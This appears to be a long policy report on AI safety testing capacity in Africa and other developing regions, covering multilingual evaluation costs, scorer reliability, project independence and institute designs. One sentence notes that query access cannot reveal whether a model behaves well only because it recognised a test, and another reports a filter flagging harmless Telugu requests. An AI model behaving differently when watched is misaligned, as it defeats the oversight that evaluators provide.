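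A scorer's reliability depends on the task as well as the language. In the February exercise, the scorer and the annotators disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six languages, but Kiswahili was not one of them. Judging an agent is harder, because the scorer has to follow a chain of actions. Even choosing between two answers, a simpler task, can go wrong in Kiswahili. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave consistent verdicts in only 48 per cent of Kiswahili cases when the two answers swapped places. The model's overall reliability score was 0.550 in Kiswahili and 0.714 in Hindi, against a proposed minimum of 0.65 for practical use.

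To make the agent safer in Telugu, Canada's annotators tried Granite Guardian, a small filter that checks each request before the agent receives it. The filter labelled 99 per cent of the fraud requests and 96.5 per cent of the sensitive-information requests as harmful. But 50 of the 79 sensitive-information requests were harmless as worded, and the danger lay in a file or in how the agent handled the task. The filter must have flagged nearly all of those too, so a ministry that installed it might block harmless requests from ordinary Telugu speakers.

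### Which African languages to test first

Azime and colleagues, who all belong to the African research network Masakhane, sort African languages by how ready they are for inclusion in safety tests. A model may still behave badly in a language they call "fully ready". They used four criteria:

- how much text and other AI data exists in the language
- how well models perform in it
- how many people speak it
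- whether it is spoken in a country with a national AI policy

The team rated fifteen languages fully ready, including Kiswahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Amharic, Somali, Zulu and Kinyarwanda. Ten are "mostly ready", among them Xhosa, Twi and Tswana, and another 33 are "emerging", such as Wolof, Lingala and Luganda. The last category, "foundational support needed", covers every African language missing from FLORES-200, a widely used set of translated sentences, except Nigerian Pidgin, which is rated fully ready. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, so nearly all of them are in this last category, including Igala, which had the worst result in LSR.

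The ranking therefore directs testers to the languages where a test is easiest to build, which may not be the ones where models fail most. That is a sensible place to start for a shared benchmark, because without enough text, translators and speakers, a test would mostly measure errors in the test itself. But a government choosing what to test before it buys a system needs tests in the languages the system will use. Similarly, a bank in Kampala that plans a chatbot in Luganda needs a Luganda test, wherever Luganda ranks.

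The policy criterion is the weakest of the four, because a national AI policy does not change how a model answers, and people in a country without one may need the test more. The criteria also leave out how reliable the automated scorers are in each language. Kiswahili ranks as fully ready, but in the July exercise the automated scores differed from people's scores on about 40 per cent of the Kiswahili tasks.

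The model scores behind the ranking are old too. They come from models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1, and some languages may rank higher with newer, stronger models. The safety results from the joint tests and LSR also come from models released before 2026, so it is unclear whether today's models have the same gaps.

Newer tests cover more languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, cites SEA-SafeguardBench, which covers Southeast Asian languages and cultures. Malay was the only Southeast Asian language in the February exercise, and the models sometimes confused it with similar languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) deals with refusals in African languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares refusals in English and Somali. It avoids one of LSR's main faults, searching answers for English phrases, by having a model sort the answers into three categories.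 An author who is a native Somali speaker then checks a sample of the model's verdicts. The bank in Kampala could similarly pay a few Luganda speakers to read a sample of the chatbot's answers before signing the contract.

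## Can researchers with little compute test AI systems independently?

The bank in Kampala could test a Luganda chatbot without any GPUs of its own. It would need a few paid readers, an internet connection and an account with the company that sells the model. Much safety testing is similar, and paying people to read the answers usually costs more than generating them. Other tests require the developer's permission, however much compute a team has. A team that can run a test once may still be unable to choose what it tests, repeat the work the next year or publish a result that embarrasses the supplier.

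### What a tester can see

The cheapest method is to query a model through a paid interface, known as an API. The tester's program sends prompts to the developer's servers and receives answers, and the developer charges by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. This works well for testing behaviour, such as whether a chatbot helps with fraud in Hausa or gives the wrong dose of a medicine. But the tester sees only the prompts and answers, which is why Faruna's tests could not show why Gemini failed. The developer can also change the model between two rounds of testing, or close the tester's account.

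A tester who downloads a model with published weights can use the same copy in every round of testing, and can examine its internal calculations as well as its answers. The hardware needed depends on the model's size. Each weight usually takes up two bytes of memory, so the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 in the February 2025 joint exercise needs about 54 gigabytes. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and needs about 810 gigabytes, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI trained for African languages, has 0.4 billion weights and fits on an ordinary laptop.

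Testers can fit a larger model onto a cheaper graphics card by storing each weight less precisely, though this may change how the model behaves. More importantly, a test of an open model is weak evidence about the closed model a ministry is about to buy.

A tester needs the developer's consent to examine a closed model's internals. With that access, a specialist could look for signs that the model contains information it leaves out of its answers, or retrain a copy to find out what it can do without its safeguards. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found no record that any had seen the internals of a proprietary system or tested one before its release. On that record, the projects' evidence came after the developers had decided to release.

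The access researchers need depends on what they are testing. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025, requires at least open-ended query access and treats access to internals as the ideal. Query access is enough to check whether the bank's chatbot gives away a customer's balance, but it is much weaker for checking whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

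### The price of 10,000 answers

Getting 10,000 answers from a closed model, with 500 tokens in each prompt and 500 in each answer, takes five million input tokens and five million output tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the input costs $10 and the output $50, for a total of $60.

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists these prices for Claude Sonnet 5 from 31 August 2026. A researcher who can wait for the answers can submit the test as a batch at half price, for $30. Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model, costs five times as much as Sonnet 5, so the same test would cost $300 without the batch discount.

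Testing costs more in languages with little training data. The software that splits text into tokens was trained mostly on English and a few other widely used languages, so it breaks words in most African languages into more pieces. If a language needs three times as many tokens, the $60 test would cost $180.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in English | 500 tokens in and 500 out, at Claude Sonnet 5's list price | $60 |
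| The same answers in a low-resource language | Three times as many tokens | $180 |
| Human checking | Three minutes per answer, 500 hours at $5 an hour | $2,500 |

The $5 wage is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because checking costs more than the low-resource answers at any wage above 36 cents an hour. One person working 40 hours a week would need twelve and a half weeks to read everything.

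The threefold penalty is a rough guess for any particular language. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared how 11 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, handle the same sentences in 19 African languages. With the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-5, the median language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. Swahili needed 1.54 times as many, Luganda 2.07 and Amharic, which has its own script, 7.36. If those ratios held for Anthropic's model, the test would cost about $92 in Swahili, $124 in Luganda and $442 in Amharic.

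Somide uses tokens per word to compare how many tokens different languages need to say the same thing, but this works only when the languages use the same number of words. Zulu expresses in one word what English needs several to say, so its true penalty is probably smaller than the 2.26 Somide reports. The choice of model can matter more than the language. Amharic's penalty drops to 2.47 with Gemma 4, a Google model with published weights.

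A model does not always work well in the languages that cost less to test. Somide found almost no correlation between a language's token penalty and the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, across 15 African languages. Wolof's penalty is only 1.52, but GPT-4o averaged 37 per cent on three benchmarks in Wolof, its lowest score in any of the 15 languages.

Exchange rates can also make testing more expensive, because developers charge in dollars. Somide reports that a dollar cost about 900 naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026, which makes the same test 51 per cent more expensive for a Nigerian team. Somide calls this a depreciation of about 70 per cent, but at those rates the naira lost about a third of its dollar value.

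The token bill could be well above $180. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and developers charge for that reasoning as output. Agents cost even more, because the model has to process a growing record of its own actions again at each step. Answers from Claude Fable 5.1 in Amharic would cost about $2,200, nearly as much as the checkers.

Researchers can cut the cost of checking much further than the cost of tokens, because they don't have to read every answer to estimate a failure rate. Checking a random sample of 400 answers takes 20 hours, costs $100 at the assumed wage, and gives the rate to within about five percentage points. A sample of 1,000 takes 50 hours and narrows the margin to about three points. But sampling works badly for rare failures. If the model gives dangerous instructions once in every 1,000 answers, a sample of 400 will miss them entirely about two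 times in three. An automated scorer can search the remaining answers for likely failures, but scorers were least reliable in languages such as Telugu and Kiswahili, so someone who reads the language still has to check the results.

These sums leave out the work of writing and translating the prompts, which again requires people who know the language. Africa's shortage of GPUs is a serious obstacle to training models and to running large ones locally, but the sums show that it is a much smaller obstacle to testing the products that banks and ministries buy.

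### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

Adan and colleagues argue that donated computing credits often don't solve most of the problem for researchers who can't afford chips, because the donor keeps control. Their framework, PAAI, sorts the arrangements behind an evaluation under four headings: power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power over a test has two parts. Design authority is control over what the test covers, what counts as harm and how answers are scored. Infrastructure authority is control over the compute, data, funding and model access the test needs. A team can have one without the other. Adan and colleagues also distinguish between setting a test's rules and contributing material to it, so a team that writes questions for someone else's test has only part of the design authority.

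Access covers the terms on which a team gets its resources, such as who may apply, how long the arrangement lasts and whether the provider can end it. Adequacy covers technical rigour and fit with local conditions. A rigorous medical test that ignores malaria could still be a poor guide for a Ugandan hospital. Independence means the team can choose what to test, run the tests, publish the findings and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

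The paper derives four situations from the two parts of power. A team that controls neither the design nor the infrastructure is in an "extractive collaboration". A team that designs the test but depends on someone else's resources is in "dependent innovation". A team that leads the design and has at least partial control of the infrastructure has "constrained independence", since money still limits what it can do. A team that runs tests others wrote is in "execution without design".

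The classification depends a good deal on the source of funding. Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as the team's own resource because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. They give less weight to credits from a cloud company, which can take them back. This distinction is reasonable for a single project, but a team whose grant has run out is no more able to repeat its test than one whose credits have expired.

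### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept twelve projects. Three researchers independently coded each project from public documents, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, is among the most independent. Its study, *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025), measured how much recorded speech OpenAI's Whisper model needs to transcribe Kinyarwanda well. The team trained the model on between 1 and 1,400 hours. With 50 hours, the model got fewer than 13 per cent of words wrong, and with 200 hours fewer than 10 per cent. In a second experiment, on Kikuyu, faulty human transcripts accounted for 38.6 per cent of the cases with high error rates, so checking the transcripts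 carefully mattered as well as the amount of data.

The work on Kinyarwanda took about 20 GPU-hours, according to Adan and colleagues, and a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for them. Even at $33 an hour, the highest GPU price in Tsado and Lee's 2024 post, they would cost $660. Sunbird chose the question, ran the experiments and released its models openly.

*AfroBench* (2023) was a larger project with less secure resources. Masakhane, the African research network, combined 22 datasets covering 64 languages and 15 tasks. The team ran open models with public testing software and queried proprietary ones through APIs. The team relied on credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI, which also develop models. It controlled the design and published independently, but would need new credits to test each new generation of models. Masakhane also made AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version that is cheaper for other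 teams to run.

In *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings* (Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues, 2023), a team in Barcelona trained an image model on Spanish scans and tested it on scans from 120 patients in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda. According to Adan and colleagues, the training and testing ran on one consumer-grade GPU. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but the development and analysis took place in Spain.

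Adan and colleagues conclude that the African sites were limited by lacking the right mix of expertise, institutional capacity and authority, not by hardware. The claim about expertise may be too sweeping. The authors' affiliations include an image-processing centre at Nile University in Egypt and the research division of Intixel, a Cairo company, so at least some of the partners probably had relevant skills. The division of work therefore looks more like a choice about who would lead than a result of missing expertise.

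| Project | Who designed it | What it ran on | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual exercise, Kenya's part | Mainly Singapore | Singapore's platform | None |
| Joint agent exercise, Kenya's part | Shared | Singapore's platform | Minimal |
| Medical model audit | Georgia Tech and Google Research | Unspecified hardware | Not assessed |
| Fetal ultrasound | Barcelona | One consumer-grade GPU | Not assessed |
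| Uhura, science and truthfulness questions | Masakhane | Company APIs, with OpenAI credits | Partial |
| AfroBench | Masakhane | Google and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| IrokoBench, a language benchmark | Masakhane | Five short-term grants and credits | Partial |
| InkubaLM | Lelapa AI | Eight GPUs, with Microsoft credits | Partial |
| Speech recognition | Sunbird AI | About 20 GPU-hours, with a grant | High |
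| SAfriSenti, sentiment in tweets | South African universities | University machines and paid cloud services | High |
| Critique of a medical benchmark | Qhala, Kenya | No model runs | For the critique only |
| Review of AI in universities | African Leadership University, Rwanda | No model runs | For the analysis only |

The two projects with high ratings, from Sunbird and the South African universities, measured how well the teams' own adapted models performed a task. Neither tested the safety of a company's product. Uhura was the only project in the table with African-led design that tested proprietary models for something close to safety. It included questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The table is therefore good evidence that African teams can run rigorous evaluations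 on small budgets, but it includes no fully independent safety test of a commercial model.

The paper's main finding is that teams with more control of infrastructure are more independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, since they count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also report, as if it were a finding from the cases, that design authority alone never raised a project above "partial". But their scale reserves "high" for teams that also control the running of the test, so a team with design authority alone could not have scored higher. The cases do show that few projects had both kinds of control.

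Some of the ratings could also have been different. Under the paper's stated rule, provider credits give a team partial control of its infrastructure. The paper gives Lelapa that rating but rates the infrastructure of Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench as external. This is probably because Lelapa used its credits to train and test its own model, while the other three depended more on companies' models or on several donors at once. Applying the stated rule would move all three from dependent innovation to constrained independence, though their ratings for independence would stay at "partial".

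The sample has other weaknesses. Two of the twelve projects ran no models, and two more are Kenya's parts in the joint exercises, which the paper analyses again. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the University of the Witwatersrand, one of the institutions behind SAfriSenti. A project that failed for lack of compute would probably have left no paper, so a search of published work may make conditions look better than they are.

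The evidence on how long access lasts is stronger because it comes from the programmes' published terms. Adan and colleagues found no company or foundation that offered these projects long-term access with automatic renewal. Amazon's research credits run for 12 months, and others last for one project or until the credit runs out. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. Cassava Technologies, an African infrastructure company, has no documented access programme for AI researchers.

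A small team could pay for API tests itself instead of relying on credits from the developer. On the assumptions above, generating 10,000 answers in low-resource languages every month and checking 400 of them would cost about $3,400 a year, plus the salary of someone to manage the work. The developer could still close the team's account. Doing without credits is less realistic for larger benchmarks such as AfroBench, which cover dozens of languages and many models.

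### Who ran the models in the joint exercises

Weak control in the African projects could simply be due to a lack of money. Adan and colleagues checked this by coding what each member of the international network of AI safety institutes did in the network's three published joint testing exercises. Kenya is the only developing economy among the ten members.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the November 2024 pilot, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described as a proof of concept. They tested the largest Llama 3.1 model on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one that covered 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The pilot's report records no African participation in that analysis.

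Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise in February 2025, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages on its Moonshot platform, wrote the guide for annotators and led the analysis. Japan and Australia ran their own tests. Kenya's team judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section about them.

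Kenya did more in the agent exercise of July 2025. It wrote ten of the roughly 80 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools the agents would use, according to the full report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Most of the other tasks came from public datasets, including 13 that France contributed from AgentDojo. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks with the rest and scored them with its own instruments. France and South Korea ran variations on the tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

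Adan and colleagues record the roles in the second and third exercises this way. "Language work" means translating prompts, judging answers or analysing results in particular languages. The pilot's report names only its three leaders.

| Member | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
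| Japan | Led and ran models | Language work |
| Australia | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark; language work | Wrote tasks and ran models |
| South Korea | Language work | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Advice | Ran models |
| United States | Advice | Did not take part |
| Canada | Language work | Language work; cybersecurity analysis |
| Kenya | Language work | Wrote tasks; language work; cybersecurity analysis |

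Kenya moved from annotating answers to designing tasks, with no documented model runs at either stage. Kenya's income cannot fully explain the lack of documented runs, because Canada has none either and could presumably have paid for the compute. On this record, Canada also contributed less to the design than Kenya did.

The table's comparison depends on what counts as running a model. Adan and colleagues do not count Canada's July trial of the Granite Guardian filter. If it does count, Kenya is the only member without a documented run, and income might matter more. However, testing one small filter involves much less than running the exercise.

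It is not clear from public documents why the work was divided this way. Kenya or Canada may have preferred to specialise in languages, or may have lacked the staff or an offer of access. "Not documented" means only that no report mentions a run, and the institutes that led an exercise may have described their own work more fully than anyone else's. Official accounts also differ on who led the July exercise. Seah and colleagues name Singapore and the United Kingdom, while the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) adds Japan. Adan and colleagues plan to interview the participants, which should help clarify these points.

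The cost of model runs is unlikely to have been the obstacle in February. Running 699 Kiswahili prompts through two models would cost about $25 at Claude Sonnet 5's price, assuming 500 tokens in and 500 out per prompt and a threefold penalty. The July tests would cost more because agents use many more tokens, but Kenya's ten tasks would still be a small job. This supports Adan and colleagues' argument that Kenya needs different terms more than extra resources.

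They recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring. The terms should be in writing and last several years, and participants should be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests they helped to build. On the public record, Kenya's part in the July exercise partly met some of these conditions, through its own tasks and shared authorship, but Kenya did not run the models. The United Kingdom co-led all three exercises and, according to the UK government, became the network's coordinator in late 2025, so it is well placed to propose such terms. By October 2026 the network had published no further exercise in which to try them.

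## Should a developing country set up its own AI safety institute?

Most developing countries should probably start with four or five people inside an existing agency, rather than a separate AI safety institute like those that Britain, Japan, Singapore and other rich countries have set up since 2023. A small team could do most of the useful work, such as testing a Luganda chatbot or representing the country in the joint exercises, sooner and for less money. It could grow into an institute later.

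### What an institute does

An institute can advise ministries, represent the country in standards bodies, collect reports of AI failures and test models. The table lists these tasks in order of the staff they need, starting with the fewest. The staff numbers are rough estimates for a small or medium-sized country whose institute pays speakers of local languages by the hour to read the models' answers.

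| Function | Staff | Compute | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise ministries | 1–2 | None | None, though a duty on ministries to ask would help |
| Take part in standards work | 1–2, with a travel budget | None | Recognition as the country's delegate |
| Collect voluntary incident reports | 2–3 | An ordinary database | Power to keep reports confidential |
| Test products before a ministry buys them | 3–5, plus paid readers | Paid access to models | A purchasing rule that allows tests |
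| Collect compulsory incident reports | 4–6 | An ordinary database | A law with penalties for not reporting |
| Test frontier models for dangerous abilities | 20 or more | GPU servers, or special access from the developer | The developer's consent |

The order would change if a country had a greater shortage of legal powers than of staff. Compulsory incident reporting needs almost no compute, but it is the only function here that depends on a legal duty to report.

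Segun and colleagues write that automated testing of frontier models is a core part of many institutes' work, but is difficult for African groups because of the compute it needs. A small institute would gain little by copying that work. Testing a bank's Luganda chatbot, which nobody abroad is likely to do, would add more than retesting a model that Britain has already examined.

Small countries could use other institutes' evaluations of frontier models instead of running their own. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by youth groups written before the February 2025 Paris summit, Podar, Baffour and colleagues recommend that institutes in rich countries give governments in the Global South early access to their evaluation reports. This would cost little, although developers might object to sharing confidential findings more widely.

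### How incident reporting works

A health chatbot tested mainly in English could miss an emergency described in another language. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi at a meeting in Delhi, recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A pregnant woman whose waters have broken should go to a clinic at once, but the phrase for this in the local language literally means that she has thrown away water.

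A nurse who finds such a mistake needs somewhere to report it. The people who receive the report would record the product, the language, what the user wrote, what the system did and whether anyone was hurt. They would then try to reproduce the failure, because otherwise they cannot tell a fault in the model from a bad connection. If the failure is real, they would ask the local company and the developer to fix it, and they would warn other clinics that use the product.

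The categories on the form also matter, because nobody can count fake sexual images, for example, if the form has no category for them. Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, plans to work with partners on a classification of gender-related harms for an incident database, according to Digital Watch.

Under a voluntary scheme, most reports will come from users, journalists and charities, since companies have little reason to report their own failures. A compulsory scheme has to define a reportable incident, set a deadline and penalise companies that don't report. Extending an existing reporting duty may be quicker than passing a new law. In India, CERT-In's directions of April 2022 already require companies to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. Such a rule would probably not cover the Malawian chatbot's mistake, because nobody attacked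 the system.

A small country may also receive too few reports to see a pattern. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations and one in ten affected users complains, a country with 50,000 conversations a month will get one report every two months. If ten such countries shared their reports, they would together get five a month.

### Four ways to organise the work

The costs below assume $40,000 a year per staff member, including overheads. Salaries vary widely, so the comparison between rows is more useful than any single figure.

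| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Time to start | Independence | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute, 15 staff | $600,000 | Two years or more | High if a law protects its budget and its right to publish | It has a name and a director but no lasting budget |
| Unit in a cybersecurity team or regulator, 4 staff | $160,000 | Months | Low to moderate, because the host controls its work | The host moves the staff to its own emergencies |
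| University network commissioned by government, 5 full-time posts | $200,000 | Six months to a year | High on methods, lower on choice of subject | The contract ends, or nobody with power acts on the findings |
| Regional institute, 30 staff and ten countries | $1.2 million, or $120,000 per country | Several years | High from any one government | Members stop paying or disagree about priorities |

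Judging by Podar and colleagues' timetable, a new institute would be slow to set up. They call for a feasibility study within six months, a plan with funding proposals within a year, and groundwork starting by the end of the second year.

A unit within an existing agency is faster to set up because its host already has an office, a payroll and some legal powers. Segun and colleagues note that African countries have computer incident response teams, but none of these hosts an AI safety office. Such a team would be a good host for work on AI-assisted cyberattacks but a poor one for complaints about police facial recognition, since it may work closely with the police. A data-protection authority is better placed to handle those complaints, as well as complaints about unfair credit scores.

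Universities may already have the people a safety institute would need. Laban Ayiro, vice-chancellor of Daystar University in Nairobi, urged Kenya's government to include private universities in AI research because they have the infrastructure and expertise, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*. He has an interest in saying so, but a short contract would test his claim cheaply. The university could publish an embarrassing result more freely than a civil servant could, though it could not order anyone to withdraw a product.

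The regional institute looks cheapest per country, but only if all ten members pay. If half dropped out, the rest would have to double their contributions or halve the staff. The institute would also employ its own testers, which is a bigger commitment than running a coordinating secretariat like ASEAN's.

### Does Kenya have an institute?

In August 2025, Segun and colleagues wrote that Africa had no dedicated AI safety institute, although they counted Kenya as a member of the international network. A year later, Adan and colleagues referred to "Kenya's AI Safety Institute" and wrote that it had a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate. Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek co-wrote both papers.

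It seems Kenya was able to join the network without a finished institute. It was a member from the launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, and a Kenyan team had worked on both joint exercises in 2025 before Segun and colleagues' paper came out. The two papers therefore probably differ over what counts as an institute. Kenya had a team that did an institute's international work, but not the dedicated research and policy centre that Segun and colleagues had in mind.

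Adan and colleagues do not say when Kenya founded its institute, which law it is based on, which ministry hosts it or what it spends, and they found no public record of dedicated compute. The only published output they attribute to the Kenyan team is the two joint reports. The clearest sign of the institute's size is that each report has about four Kenyan authors, which they estimate from the order of the names. Singapore has about 12 authors on each report, and Australia has 14 on the second. The number of authors may differ from the number of staff, but a team of four would fit easily inside another agency.

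Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 requires 152 billion shillings, or about $1.2 billion, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. That sum covers training and the use of AI in health care, farming and schools as well as governance, so it should not be read as the institute's budget.

Kenya has also been adding other bodies with related jobs. In June 2026 the cabinet set up a standing committee to steer the AI strategy and put safeguards in place, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. EY (2026) reported that month that an AI bill would create an advisory committee on emerging risks, with members from the data-protection commissioner's office, business and civil society. The ICT Security Directorate is helping to draft a separate AI policy. A hospital with a faulty chatbot might not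 know which of these bodies to call. The bill could solve this by giving the institute a legal basis and a clear list of duties, or it could just add another advisory body.

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, is also working with Australia, Britain and other countries on a declaration about AI safety, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*, and Kenya's own efforts focus particularly on protecting children. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic in September 2026, days after the company named the country in a report on threats. The agreement covers AI safety and evaluation, education, health care and public services, according to KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration*.

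The agreement could help the institute because Anthropic can see misuse of its models that Kenyan agencies cannot. A written promise to pass on such cases would be valuable for incident reporting. But Anthropic would also be a partner of the government whose institute might test its products. Kenya could reduce this conflict of interest by insisting on the right to publish the institute's test results without Anthropic's approval.

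### India's institute

India has an AI safety institute but is not a member of the international network. Its IT minister announced the institute in January 2025 as a "hub and spoke" model, in which a small central body sets priorities and universities and research organisations do much of the work. The government created it through the IndiaAI Mission, which also runs the national GPU pool, rather than through a separate law.

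In March 2024 the cabinet approved an original budget for the mission of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. Only 0.2 per cent of this, 20.46 crore (about $2.5 million), was for the safety programme under which the institute was later created. That is about $500,000 a year, close to the estimate above for an institute with 15 staff. The allocation predates the institute, so later spending may be different.

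Using universities makes sense in India because they have much of the expertise. At the Delhi meeting in February 2026, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission named the Indian Institute of Technology Madras as one of the few places with relevant research. He also said that India had no specific benchmarks for testing models in its 22 official languages, so this important part of the work was still undone more than a year after the announcement.

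The July 2025 exercise tested agents in Hindi and Telugu, where the automated scorers were weak. Because India is not in the network, there was no Indian member institution to help correct the scorers.

The Mythos episode is a good argument for using existing agencies. CERT-In, the finance ministry and the central bank handled much of India's response, and they already had authority over companies or banks. A new institute would have needed their help to make banks act.

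Brazil, Malaysia, Nigeria and Rwanda are not members of the network either. India has an institute without being a member, so the membership list doesn't show whether these four have institutes. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab told the Delhi meeting that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own institutes in the near term.

Eswatini has launched an AI standards centre instead. It aims to strengthen consumer protection, reduce dependence on outside assessments and help African businesses adopt AI responsibly (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). These aims are closer to product testing than to research on frontier models, which may suit a country of just over a million people.

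### The proposal for an African institute

Segun and colleagues want one AI safety institute for all of Africa. It would test locally developed models, study the risks that AI poses on the continent and develop policies to reduce them. It would also set up local teams for particular problems, such as political disinformation, help national regulators and represent African priorities abroad. They also want it to obtain advanced compute to evaluate frontier models.

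The institute is one part of a five-point plan. The other parts are:

- laws and policies that put the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- public education about AI, from schools to ministries
- an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years

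Several of these would support the institute. The benchmarks would give it tests to run, and the forum would publish an annual report on risks, incidents and gaps in the rules. It would also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African countries, which could get the institute better access to models than one country could get alone. But a yearly report would come too late to warn a clinic about a dangerous chatbot, so the institute would still need its own system for urgent incidents.

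Another risk is that a government could use the early warning system against its critics. The system would monitor social media, messages and radio for harmful content, and the plan does not say who would run it. Segun and colleagues themselves report that Nigeria's government asked Twitter in 2022 for access that would let it delete posts it disliked. An institute that handles complaints about government AI should probably have no part in this monitoring.

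The proposal also gives no budget, staff numbers or host country. The proposed institute's first task, testing locally developed models, seems too narrow when so many of the systems Africans use come from abroad. Imported chatbots are cheap to test through a paid interface, so an African institute could start with those and leave the advanced compute until later. But a continental body would have to decide which of more than 2,000 languages and 55 African Union members to serve first, and a small country might wait years for a test it needs urgently.

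### Would an institute take experts away from regulators?

A new AI safety institute could weaken a country's regulators by hiring their experts. Suppose a country has 20 people who know how to evaluate an AI model, and six of them work for the central bank, the health regulator and the data-protection authority. An institute with 15 posts and better pay would probably hire some of those six. Even if it then produced excellent reports on unsafe products, the authorities with the power to ban those products might have nobody left who understood the reports. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the technology company Cognizant, told the Delhi meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe", and moving experts out of regulators would make penalties even less likely.

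The best argument for sharing a team of evaluators is that most regulators don't need one full-time. If five regulators each need ten weeks of specialist work a year, one person could do nearly all of it, whereas five separate hires would spend much of the year on other things or leave for a company. A shared team would also give evaluators colleagues to learn from. It could recruit from outside the regulators too, since Segun and colleagues say that Africans abroad, universities and civil-society groups do much of the current research and policy work on AI safety.

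This reply is convincing for a team of four that has to help regulators, but much less so for an institute of 15 that wants to study frontier models. It also depends on the terms of employment. The team should pay its staff no more than the regulators pay theirs, lend the regulators staff for difficult cases and let them choose some of the tests. Kenya's team is small enough to try this, and could lend the data-protection commissioner an evaluator for one investigation to see whether the result changes what the commissioner does.

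## What can governments in a region achieve through a shared AI safety network?

Neighbouring governments can share the parts of AI safety work that are the same in every country. Suppose the eleven members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, all want to test health chatbots. An evaluator on $40,000 a year might spend six months deciding what counts as a dangerous answer, writing the questions and drafting a guide for the people who judge the replies, which would cost $20,000. Translation and local readers might add $3,000 in each country. Eleven governments working alone would spend a total of $253,000. If they shared the evaluator's work, they would spend $53,000.

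Governments would save much less on the language work. Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore could share a test in Malay, but it would not help a clinic in Phnom Penh, which needs Khmer speakers to read answers in Khmer.

Governments could also lend experts to one another, much as regulators within one country could share a team. Confidentiality makes this harder across borders, because a central bank may not want a foreign official to read its banks' incident records.

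A region can also bargain with AI companies as a group. ASEAN's members have about 700 million people (ASEAN, 2026), while Laos has about 8 million and would struggle to get into a programme like Glasswing on its own. But India has twice ASEAN's population and still seems to have waited about seven months for access to Mythos. A joint position also requires members to want the same thing. Singapore, where many foreign technology companies have regional offices, may not want to press them as hard as Cambodia does.

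ASEAN works by consensus, so members of a network can usually agree only to what the least willing member will accept. Progress can also be slow. The binding agreement on forest-fire smoke that ASEAN states signed in 2002 provided for a coordinating centre, but in May 2026 their leaders were still looking forward to the centre's full operation in Indonesia.

Members' capacity is uneven too. Singapore's institute led the testing in the international network's 2025 joint exercises, while Timor-Leste joined ASEAN only in October 2025. If Singapore designed most of a regional test, its neighbours could be left judging answers to questions written by someone else, as Kenya was in February 2025.

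### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

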